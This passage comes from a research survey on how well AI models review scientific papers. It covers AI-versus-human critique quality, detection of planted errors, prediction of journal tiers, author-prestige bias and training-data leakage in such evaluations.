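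Gemini's and Claude's rankings of the 75 papers matched closely, with a correlation of 0.907, while GPT-5.4's correlation with each of them was only about 0.32. Ravideshik and Kejriwal take the agreement between Gemini and Claude as evidence that the scores reflect real quality, and suggest that GPT-5.4 applies different criteria.

But part of that match comes from large differences between the research agents. If two reviewers agreed only that the 15 FARS papers were better than the other 60, and otherwise ranked papers at random, their correlation would be about 0.48. Ravideshik and Kejriwal also point out that Gemini and Claude both correlate at 0.961 with a combined score, which is unsurprising because that score includes their own. No human graded the papers, so we can't tell from the study whether GPT-5.4 or the other two models came closer to an expert's view.

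The comparison between agents also has weaknesses. The proposals came from FARS, and this may have favoured its own papers. The AI Scientist wrote three papers per proposal, and a language model merged them into one before review, so the AI Scientist's scores partly reflect how well the merging worked.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, from October 2026, used newer reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, but only five papers. Each model reviewed every paper twice. The models were prompted to judge whether the paper would get into a workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions, and whether it would get into the main track of a leading venue that accepts 25% to 30%.

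| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Good enough for a workshop | Yes in all 10 reviews | Yes in 3, borderline in 7 |
| Good enough for a main conference | Borderline in 4, no in 6 | No in all 10 |
| Average gap between two reviews of one paper | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Gemini and Muse each scored the same paper fairly consistently, but their scores differed by 1.3 points on average. They disagreed most about a paper on temperature forecasts. Gemini gave it 6 out of 10 and recommended minor revisions both times, while Muse gave it 4 both times and once recommended rejection. Testing whether the two models rank papers similarly would take many more papers.

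In a study by Leysen and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon also reviewed the ICLR 2027 submissions and gave them an average score of 6.6. It therefore seems to rate the agent's papers below a typical conference submission, although the two studies used different instructions and papers from different fields.

The reviewers of the agent's papers also knew that an AI system had written them, which could have lowered their scores. Leysen and colleagues tested this effect by changing only the statement about AI use in each submission. All six reviewers in their test gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI. Ratings from Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Jev also fell significantly when the statement said that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the text while the authors checked each step. Statements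 that AI had helped with writing or code had no detectable effect.

When one of these AI reviewers was the only judge in a simulated conference, disclosing that an agent did the research made the reviewer more likely to reject the same manuscript. For papers that would otherwise have been accepted, the risk of rejection rose by 8 to 18 percentage points in the cases where the effect was statistically significant.

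## How good are the criticisms that AI reviewers write?

A review contains criticisms and a verdict, and a reviewer can be good at one but bad at the other. An author can check each criticism against the paper and ignore the wrong ones, so a review with three good points and two mistakes is still useful. Someone who wants to know whether a research agent's paper is publishable needs a sound verdict, which requires the reviewer to find the serious problems and weigh them correctly. Comparing AI verdicts with human decisions does not show whether the criticisms behind them are true or worth making.

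### How experts rate individual criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms one at a time. The criticisms came from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the referees' reports, and the papers' authors had posted their original manuscripts online, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the referees. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They had the manuscript, the supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites. Each could make up to five criticisms per paper.

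Scientists from each paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the importance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those rated above 0. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, rated 2 and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

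| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a higher fully positive rate than the top-rated human (*p* = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from that human. All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but they made up for it because more of their correct criticisms were important.

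The fully positive rate favours short lists. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average and AI reviews 4.2. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to the top-rated humans and 259 to GPT-5.2, so the best referee gave authors about twice as many excellent criticisms, along with more minor ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard the limit of five criticisms as a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it could also have helped by making them leave out their weaker points. But in a later test with an AI judge, GPT-5.4's criticisms were no worse when it could make up to fifteen.

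The scientists were less favourable to AI when they compared whole reviews. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of comparisons, Claude's in 32.1% and Gemini's in 30.3%. This is a demanding comparison, because the top-rated human was the best of up to three reviewers.

The ratings are also fairly noisy. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but since most criticisms were correct, much of that agreement would have happened by chance (kappa was 0.28). They agreed on importance 60% of the time. The scientists also knew which criticisms came from AI, which could have influenced their ratings for or against it.

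The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not releasing enough material for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but the research groups at CERN keep that material internal, and nobody expects authors to publish it. The scientists also often complained that the AI said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave the correction as a numbered equation and explained it. The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for their statistical rigour. They also liked that the AI read the submitted code, which one expert admitted to rarely having time to do.

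### Overlap between AI and human criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also looked at whether different reviewers made the same criticisms. They counted two criticisms as a match if both made the same point about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and it agreed with people on 92.7% of test pairs.

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review of the paper. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. They were a little less likely to be of the highest importance than the criticisms that humans had also made.

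One AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a given human referee made, and another human referee made 26%. The AI reviewer did as well as the second referee only because referees repeat so few of each other's points. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same point as only 46%. An author who received three AI reviews instead of three human ones would therefore miss about half of the specific advice.

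AI reviewers make the same criticisms as each other much more often than human referees do. If you take one criticism from each of two reviews of the same paper, they match 20.9% of the time when both reviews are by AIs and 3.4% when both are by humans. This sixfold gap is partly due to AI reviews containing fewer criticisms, so that each match makes up a larger share of the possible pairs. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms in a review reduces the gap to threefold, with about 0.9 matches per AI criticism and 0.3 per human criticism.

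A second AI reviewer adds less variety than a second human would. The same problem affects panels of AI judges. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes, because the models made many of the same errors.

### Which review do people prefer?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared whole reviews, using human reviews written under unusually good conditions. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. They don't focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered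 a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

The comparison covered all 124 eligible papers submitted between 2019 and 2026, with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the human ones. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

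King and Worthington report that AI reviews won between 87% and 100% of comparisons against human reviews, depending on the judge and the aspect of the review. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time in the overall ranking. When GPT-5.5 could also read the paper, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. If the 30 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 95%, so the editors' preference is clear even in this small sample.

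King and Worthington also found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no invented sources. According to Turner, the AI reviews kept their lead when the comparison was limited to reviews of similar length, and when the human reviews were rewritten in an AI style. Longer reviews or better prose are therefore unlikely to fully explain that lead. But King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision, or whether the reviews would help an editor decide what to publish.

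A paper's own authors may be better judges of a review, because they know the work and have to act on the advice. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) took 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, and asked each paper's authors to rank three AI reports on it by usefulness. They registered their plan in advance and hid which system had written each report. One report came from a single pass by a leading model. The other two came from tools that Havranek and Irsova had built, in which several AI agents debate the paper. They expected these tools to rank higher, but the papers' authors ranked the single pass above them by 0.66 and 0.57 places on average, even though one of the tools processed roughly thirty times as much text.

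Some authors also remembered the report from their journal's referee, and they usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last. The AI judges may have misjudged what was useful to authors, but the authors were relying on memory and knew that the human report had come from their journal. Comparing the three AI reports was fairer, because the authors did not know which system had written each one. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of these three reports, would have ranked a debate tool first.

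AI judges can also be too generous. Kim, Yoon and colleagues turned their study into an automated benchmark by replacing the scientists with an AI judge. The judge rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as fully positive, whereas the scientists had given that rating to 60% on a slightly different set of papers. In earlier checks, the judge had agreed with individual scientists about as often as they agreed with each other. A judge that is too lenient can still agree with scientists this often, because most criticisms deserve a favourable rating.

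### AI reviews at a real conference

The largest trial of AI reviews took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review. A multi-step system built on GPT-5 wrote all the AI reviews in less than 24 hours (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

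Authors, referees and chairs who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and for suggestions on improving the paper. They also felt that the AI overemphasized minor problems, as the scientists in the *Nature* study had. About one in seven of the referees and chairs said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and more than half said it had not. About half thought it had found problems that human reviewers would have missed. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer and who knew which review came from AI, so they do not establish how many criticisms were correct.

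Some indirect evidence suggests that AI reviews make papers better. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them online, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Gehrunger also compares 656 mathematics papers from before August 2026 with 137 from August and September. The share with at least one counterexample to something they stated, including cases of loose wording, fell from 64% to 39%. The share in which a central claim needed reworking fell from 6% to 1.5% (only two papers). More careful checking with AI could explain the improvement, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

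### Finding planted errors

People's ratings of a review show what they think of its criticisms, but are a poor way to find out what the reviewer missed. Several researchers have therefore inserted errors into papers and counted how many the AI reviewers found.

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The worst of four current models detected 17.0% of the flaws, and the best detected 60.5%. The models also reviewed the original articles, and 605 of their 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them.

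Hamroun treats these harsh recommendations as a failure because the articles had already passed review at leading journals. But published papers can still contain errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published machine-learning papers, and people who checked a sample of 316 confirmed that 263 were genuine. Some of the models' recommendations for revision may have been reasonable. The disagreement between the models is stronger evidence against them, since they reviewed the same articles and cannot all have been right. A model that always recommends major revision or rejection also doesn't help an editor choose between papers.

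Human reviewers miss many planted errors too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a trial in which 203 reviewers caught an average of about a third of the ten major errors in a paper. 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors. Hamroun's best model had a higher detection rate than these reviewers and the worst had a lower one, but the comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different.

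Several AI reviewers together can find many more errors than the best one alone. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is consistent with the heavy overlap found by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, because reviewers can agree on the most obvious problems and still differ on the rest.

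Litvak did not measure false positives, so we don't know how many wrong complaints an author would have to read to find those 93 errors. The experiment in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes an unaltered copy of each paper to measure false positives. It also spreads the planted errors across three other copies, so that no copy has an unrealistic number of them.

Newer models still miss many problems. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), eleven models reviewed 200 mathematics papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in 46% of the papers, and no other model did so in more than 24.5%. Together, the models found 90% of the issues. The only serious issue they all missed was a claim in the prose.

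An AI reviewer may also mention the flawed part of a paper without explaining what is wrong with it. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) covers 1,445 AI reviews of 31 papers in which a figure contradicted the text. Only 47 reviews identified the contradiction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of them. The other five models mentioned the flawed element in 55% of their reviews but explained the problem in fewer than 1%. Access to figures does not always help. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two older models found fewer planted errors when given the figures as well as the text.

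### Why the studies disagree

An AI reviewer can win nearly every comparison with human reviewers and still miss a large share of planted errors. An editor comparing two reviews sees only what the reviewers wrote, so if both missed a fatal flaw, the editor may never learn about it and will probably prefer the review with more detailed and constructive advice. The rapidPeer comparison and Hamroun's test therefore measure different abilities.

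How good an AI reviewer looks also depends on which humans it is compared with. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared AI with the best and worst referees of each paper, whose correctness differed by 13 percentage points. An AI reviewer that made mistakes in 15% of its criticisms would be correct less often than the best referees but more often than the worst. King and Worthington used well-paid experts, but asked them for advice rather than a decision. Hamroun's planted-flaw test had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether AI is better or worse than human referees.

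The models and their instructions also differed. King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting and asked for comprehensive advice, while the *Nature* study used the older Opus 4.5 and allowed only five criticisms. A newer model with more reasoning might well make fewer mistakes, which could explain why the AI reviewer was more accurate than humans in King and Worthington's study but less accurate than the best humans in the *Nature* study. Older comparisons also disagree. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, where human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and one of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

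Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Researchers could learn more by planting errors in unpublished papers, giving people and current models the same instructions, and having experts check every criticism without knowing who wrote it.

### Does good criticism mean a trustworthy verdict?

People have used GPT-5 both to criticize papers and to judge whether they should be accepted. Survey respondents at AAAI valued the criticisms from a system built on it. In a separate study, led by Verma, six OpenAI models were given 137 manuscripts from the 2017 ACL conference, along with the conference's own reviewing guidelines. GPT-5 and o3 accepted nearly two-thirds of the papers, and the other four models accepted almost all of them, while the conference had accepted less than 25% of its submissions. The AAAI system used GPT-5 in a more elaborate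 way, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model can evidently write useful criticisms without being selective about which papers it accepts.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer made 45% of the best human criticisms on the benchmark by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, more than the other two public reviewing tools they tested. But it also gives favourable written verdicts to about half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

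One reason is that a review is useful if it finds even one real problem, but an "accept" is reliable only if the reviewer would have caught every serious one. Suppose a paper has four serious flaws and a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each, independently. The reviewer will almost certainly find at least one, but will find all four only 41% of the time. An author who fixed everything in the review would often still have a flawed paper.

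A review that finds no serious flaw is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose 30% of papers have a serious flaw and the AI reviewer never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer detects 60.5% of flaws, as the best model in Hamroun's test did, a review that finds nothing lowers the probability of a flaw from 30% to 14%. If it detects 17%, as the worst model did, the probability falls only to 26%. A specific criticism is more informative, because someone can check whether it is correct.

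A reviewer also has to recognise how serious a problem is. In the *K2-Horizon* test, the models gave the right severity and classification for only 41% to 56% of the issues they found. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested several kinds of automatic reviewer on papers with flaws planted in the reasoning linking the results to the claims, and the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. A review that hardly changes when a paper's conclusions stop following from its results cannot be a good guide to whether those conclusions are justified.

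A reviewer that finds every error still has to judge whether the research is worth publishing. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on papers from two finance meetings. The model's ratings of correctness and exposition helped predict which papers leading finance journals later published, but its ratings of originality and significance added nothing. Giving it a guide with instructions to weigh importance did not help. When the scientists in the *Nature* study rated AI criticisms as important, they were judging whether fixing a problem would improve the paper, not whether the research itself was important.

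## Can people or AI models tell which journal tier a paper belongs to?

Importance is hard to score directly, so some evaluators ask the more familiar question of what kind of journal would publish a paper. The resulting tier rating gives the developer of a research agent an idea of how far a paper is from a top journal. Unlike most quality ratings, it is also one that evaluators can test on ordinary papers by waiting to see where they appear.

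### The Unjournal's scale

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and other social sciences. It publishes their reports and ratings but does not accept or reject papers. Under its *Guidelines for evaluators*, experts rate a paper's journal tier from 0 to 5 and can use decimals such as 4.6.

| Rating | Kind of journal |
|---|---|
| 5 | Top journal |
| 4 | Top field journal |
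| 3 | Strong field journal |
| 2 | Decent field journal |
| 1 | Somewhat valuable journal |
| 0 | None (little or no value) |

Each expert gives two ratings on this scale. The first is the tier the paper deserves, meaning where it would appear if journals were fair and consistent, ignored status and connections, and applied The Unjournal's criteria. The second is a prediction of where it will appear. The two could differ even if every journal were fair, because The Unjournal gives less weight to originality and more to practical usefulness than most journals do. A careful study that applies a standard method to an important health programme might deserve a 4 but be more likely to appear in a journal rated 3.

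Every rating comes with a 90% credible interval, the range that the expert considers 90% likely to contain the true value. If an expert predicts 3.5 with an interval from 2.5 to 4.5, and the paper appears in a top field journal (4), the interval contains the outcome. Over many papers, a well-calibrated expert's intervals should contain the outcome about 90% of the time. They should also be narrow, since an interval from 0 to 5 always contains the outcome but is uninformative. Calibration can be checked only for predictions of where a paper will be published, because no later event can settle which tier it deserved.

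The Unjournal says in *Why these guidelines/metrics?* that it hopes to compare its evaluations with traditional publication outcomes. This takes time because authors may post a working paper long before they submit it to a journal. The paper may improve a lot in the meantime, so a wrong prediction does not always mean the expert misjudged the draft. As of April 2026, *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) still listed the comparison of human and AI tier predictions with actual venues as future work.

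### How AI ratings compare with the experts'

Klotzbücher and colleagues gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, the same papers and rating guidelines as The Unjournal's experts. The model had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving scores. Their main results concern the form's overall quality rating, not its tier ratings. This rating is the paper's percentile among all serious research in its area from the last three years. They compared the model's ratings with the experts' on 45 papers, which had an average of 1.9 expert ratings each.

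GPT-5 Pro gave an average rating of 80.6, compared with 74.2 from the experts. It gave few extreme ratings, so it tended to miss the papers that experts rated especially high or low. The experts' own ratings differed by 30 to 40 points on some papers.

The rank correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average, but an average is less noisy than one person's rating. After correcting for this, Klotzbücher and colleagues get 0.44 and conclude that the model's ratings are comparable to those of an additional expert. The sample is too small to be sure, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

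The conclusion also depends on which correlation is used. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the papers, while ordinary (Pearson) correlation also reflects the distances between ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.57 between two experts, but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. The model therefore ordered the papers about as well as another expert would, but was worse at judging how far apart they were.

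Some AI models rate papers lower than experts do. On 33 papers that several models rated, *Appendix A* of the same study shows that GPT-5 Pro was 5.1 points above the experts on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 5.3 points below them and Claude Opus 4.6 was 7.6 points below. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings still had a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with the experts' average, close to the 0.58 between two experts on these papers. GPT-5 Pro scored papers 17 points lower than the experts did on openness and replicability, a criterion on which two experts' ratings were essentially unrelated.

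### Averaging three raters

The Unjournal's scale is ordinal, meaning that its labels only rank the tiers. If three raters give one paper a 2, a 3 and a 5, the average is 3.33, which suggests a strong field journal. Averaging assumes that all the steps are equal, so that moving from a decent field journal to a strong one is worth as much as moving from a top field journal to a top journal. Many economists would disagree. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes the weight that many of them place on the top five journals as "astronomical".

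If tiers 2, 3, 4 and 5 are instead worth 1, 2, 4 and 10 points, their order is unchanged, but the same three ratings average 4.33, slightly more than the 4 points for a top field journal. The paper has moved up a tier even though its ratings haven't changed. The median rating is tier 3 with either set of values, which makes it a safer summary, though it doesn't show how much one rater liked the paper. Fractional ratings such as 4.6 allow finer distinctions but don't make the steps between tiers equal.

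Some measures of agreement have a similar problem. Kappa in its usual form treats scores of 2 and 3 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 0 and 5. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, treats closer scores as a smaller disagreement.

### Sorting management research into four tiers

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the most detailed test of tier rating so far. The researchers turned 120 articles from 19 management journals into short research pitches that gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The management experts on their team had sorted the journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and 30 of the pitches came from each tier. The correct answer for a pitch was the tier of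 its journal.

In March 2026, eleven leading models of the time sorted the pitches using instructions based on experts' criteria. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each, and 174 junior researchers also sorted them. Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) four models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with the tier of the journal that published them.

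| Who sorted the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven | 38.8% |
| Individual editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which excludes 31 of the 120 pitches for the editors and board members. The tied pitches were probably harder than average, so the vote may look slightly better than it should. But editors normally judge a whole paper, and these raters did not see the methods and results, which contain much of what makes a paper publishable. The 41.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well editors could place complete manuscripts.

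Agreement among the editors and board members was only 0.047 by kappa but 0.307 by ordinal alpha. Gong and colleagues conclude that the raters roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

The leading models also had trouble with the boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. The models did much better when choosing the better of two pitches. GPT-5.2 was right in 78.7% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.3%, where guessing would give 50%. This is one argument for testing AI-written papers in tournaments against published ones, because judges would only have to compare papers, not assign them to tiers.

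Fine-tuning seems to have helped mostly with locating the boundaries between tiers. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from roughly chance to 55.0% when sorting into four tiers, but only from 76.0% to 84.3% when comparing pairs. Newer models without fine-tuning had not closed the gap by May 2026, when GPT-5.5 placed 27.1% of the management pitches in the correct tier.

### What the fine-tuned models may have learned

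The fine-tuned models learned to predict past editorial decisions. Gong and colleagues argue that these decisions reflect a field's collective taste, which individual experts apply inconsistently and cannot fully put into words. A model trained on thousands of decisions could learn what those decisions have in common.

The models may also have learned to recognise journals. The management test included only 19, and all articles from the same journal had the same tier. If one journal publishes many papers on family businesses, for example, a model could learn to put such pitches in that journal's tier without judging the idea. The same applies to theories that appear often in a journal, or to any of its writing style that remains in the pitches.

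Gong and colleagues reply that if such cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would have done better than chance, because they probably already know which journals are prestigious. This reply is weak because knowing that a journal is prestigious does not help a model recognise an anonymous pitch from it, whereas fine-tuning could teach it to do so.

Some of their other results fit the journal explanation at least as well. They repeated the experiment in seven more fields, with 200 pitches in each. Across all eight fields, the best fine-tuned model in each scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). If editorial decisions are as inconsistent as the NeurIPS experiments suggest, a model that judged only merit could hardly predict them 85.5% of the time from a pitch without methods or results. But authors also choose where to submit, and their choices may sort papers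 more consistently than editors do.

The models trained on management pitches averaged only 32.4% to 37.9% in the other seven fields, so most of what they had learned applied only to management. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. It seems that the larger model had learned something about the ideas themselves, while the smaller one relied heavily on the detail or wording of the full pitch. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent data. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, perhaps because standards had risen.

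A stronger test would leave whole journals out of the training data and ask the model to predict which tier their papers belong to. The model could still succeed by judging the ideas, but not by recognising the journals.

Even a model that passed this test might judge AI-written papers poorly. It would have learned only from published articles, so its lowest tier would consist of papers that some journal accepted. It would have to put an AI-written paper that no journal should publish into one of the four tiers.

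### Journal quartiles in transplantation research

Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, tried a similar task in medicine with small, older open models, including Llama 3.3 and Mistral 7B. They collected 200 papers from 2024 and 2025, with 50 from each quartile of a journal ranking, and asked five models to name the quartile. A retrieval system gave the models passages from the full papers.

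The models placed 25% to 35% of the papers in the correct quartile, depending on the model and the run, compared with 25% for guessing. They were correct or one quartile off for 76% to 84% of the papers, but a rater who put every paper in the second quartile would score 75% on this measure. Llama 3.3 apparently did this in one pilot set-up, where it scored exactly 25% and 75%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the 76% to 84% scores mainly reflect the models' preference for the two middle quartiles. In the main test, Llama 3.3 put at most one of the 200 papers in the bottom quartile.

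They also gave each paper a prestigious affiliation, a less prestigious one or none, and found no clear bias towards prestige. The models had only four possible answers, though, so a small shift in a model's assessment would usually not change its answer.

### Economics papers and famous authors

Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a finer scale. They gave four models 1,000 papers from 100 ranked economics journals, with author and journal names removed. The models were Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, all at least a year and a half old. Each model acted as a reviewer for a top-five journal and recommended a decision from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

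All four models gave higher average scores to papers from higher-ranked journals, and the pattern held within most subfields. But the scores were far too generous for a top-five journal, averaging 3.7 for GPT-4o mini and 5.7 for Llama on a scale where 4 means minor revisions. Each model recommended rejection for fewer than 10% of the papers.

The trend is also too weak to show which tier a single paper belongs to. Papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals scored at most about half a point more than papers from the other ranked journals, and scores for individual papers had a standard deviation of roughly 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, a half-point gap means that a paper from the top group would outscore one from a lower group only about 70% of the time.

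The test also included 120 fake papers written by AI, which averaged about 1,400 words. Most of the models rated them about the same as papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of journals, or slightly lower. But GPT-4o mini rated them about half a point higher than papers from the top 25 journals, after adjustment for length and subfield. This adjustment is uncertain because real papers are much longer. Still, a model that follows journal rankings on human papers can badly misjudge AI-written ones.

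In a second experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues added different names and institutions to 330 papers and compared the scores with those for anonymous versions. GPT-4o mini scored the same paper 0.39 points higher when it carried the name of a leading male economist. That increase was larger than the difference between its scores for papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma and Llama also gave higher scores to papers carrying famous economists' names, and all three models raised scores less for famous women than for famous men. Random names made no detectable difference. All four models scored papers higher if the authors were from MIT or Harvard, and Gemma scored papers lower if they were from universities in Singapore, Thailand or South Africa.

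Human reviewers also favor well-known authors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when it carried a Nobel laureate's name, 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it carried the name of a little-known co-author.

How much of a mistake this is depends on which of The Unjournal's two questions the rater is answering. Famous economists get into leading journals more easily, so an author's name helps predict where a paper will appear, but it should not change the tier the text deserves. A test of AI-written papers should therefore hide author names, because a human name could raise a paper's rating.

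### When the model already knows the answer

A model's training data may include where a paper was published, a problem known as leakage. Removing the journal's name from the paper does not solve this, because the model may still recognise the paper from its title or argument. If a model can place 35% of papers in the right tier from their content, but has memorised the journal for one paper in five, its measured accuracy will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 48%, which is 13 percentage points too high.

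Evaluators can reduce leakage by using papers that appeared after the model's training data ended. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used ranked-journal papers published from late 2024 onwards and models whose training data, by their account, ended by July 2024. Gong and colleagues used only articles that appeared after June 2025, but the companies behind the leading models do not disclose their full training data. Those models scored close to chance, however, so leakage cannot have helped them much.

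A recent publication date only partly protects against a model recognizing an economics paper, because drafts circulate for years before publication. The model may know who wrote the paper, how often others cited the draft and what people thought of it, all of which help predict where it will be published. Pataranutaporn and colleagues offer some evidence that recognition was not the main factor in Gemma's ratings. The ratings barely varied with journal rank when Gemma saw 1% of the text or less, and the pattern became clear only when it saw half or more.

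Leakage is harder to exclude in the comparison with The Unjournal's experts. The papers date from 2017 to 2025, GPT-5 Pro's training data run to September 2024, and The Unjournal publishes its evaluations. The model could therefore have read some of the ratings it was supposed to match. Klotzbücher and colleagues told it to ignore anything it knew about a paper's authors or publication history, but concede that they cannot fully rule out leakage. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025), an earlier description of the project, describes a plan to test papers whose evaluations were not yet public.

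If a model's benchmark accuracy comes partly from leakage, meaning that its training data showed where the papers were published, it will be less accurate on new AI-written papers, which have no publication history. The cleanest test is to record the model's predictions before any journal has made a decision, then compare them with the decisions.

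## How do AI-written papers fare in head-to-head comparisons with published ones?

AI models that are poor at assigning a paper to a journal tier can still be fairly good at choosing the better of two papers. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich relies on this ability. Its agents write economics papers on the effects of government policies, and an AI judge compares pairs of papers, matching the AI-written ones against each other and against published ones. The published papers, which come from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* (AEJ: Policy), a leading field journal, win most of their matches.

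### How the tournament works

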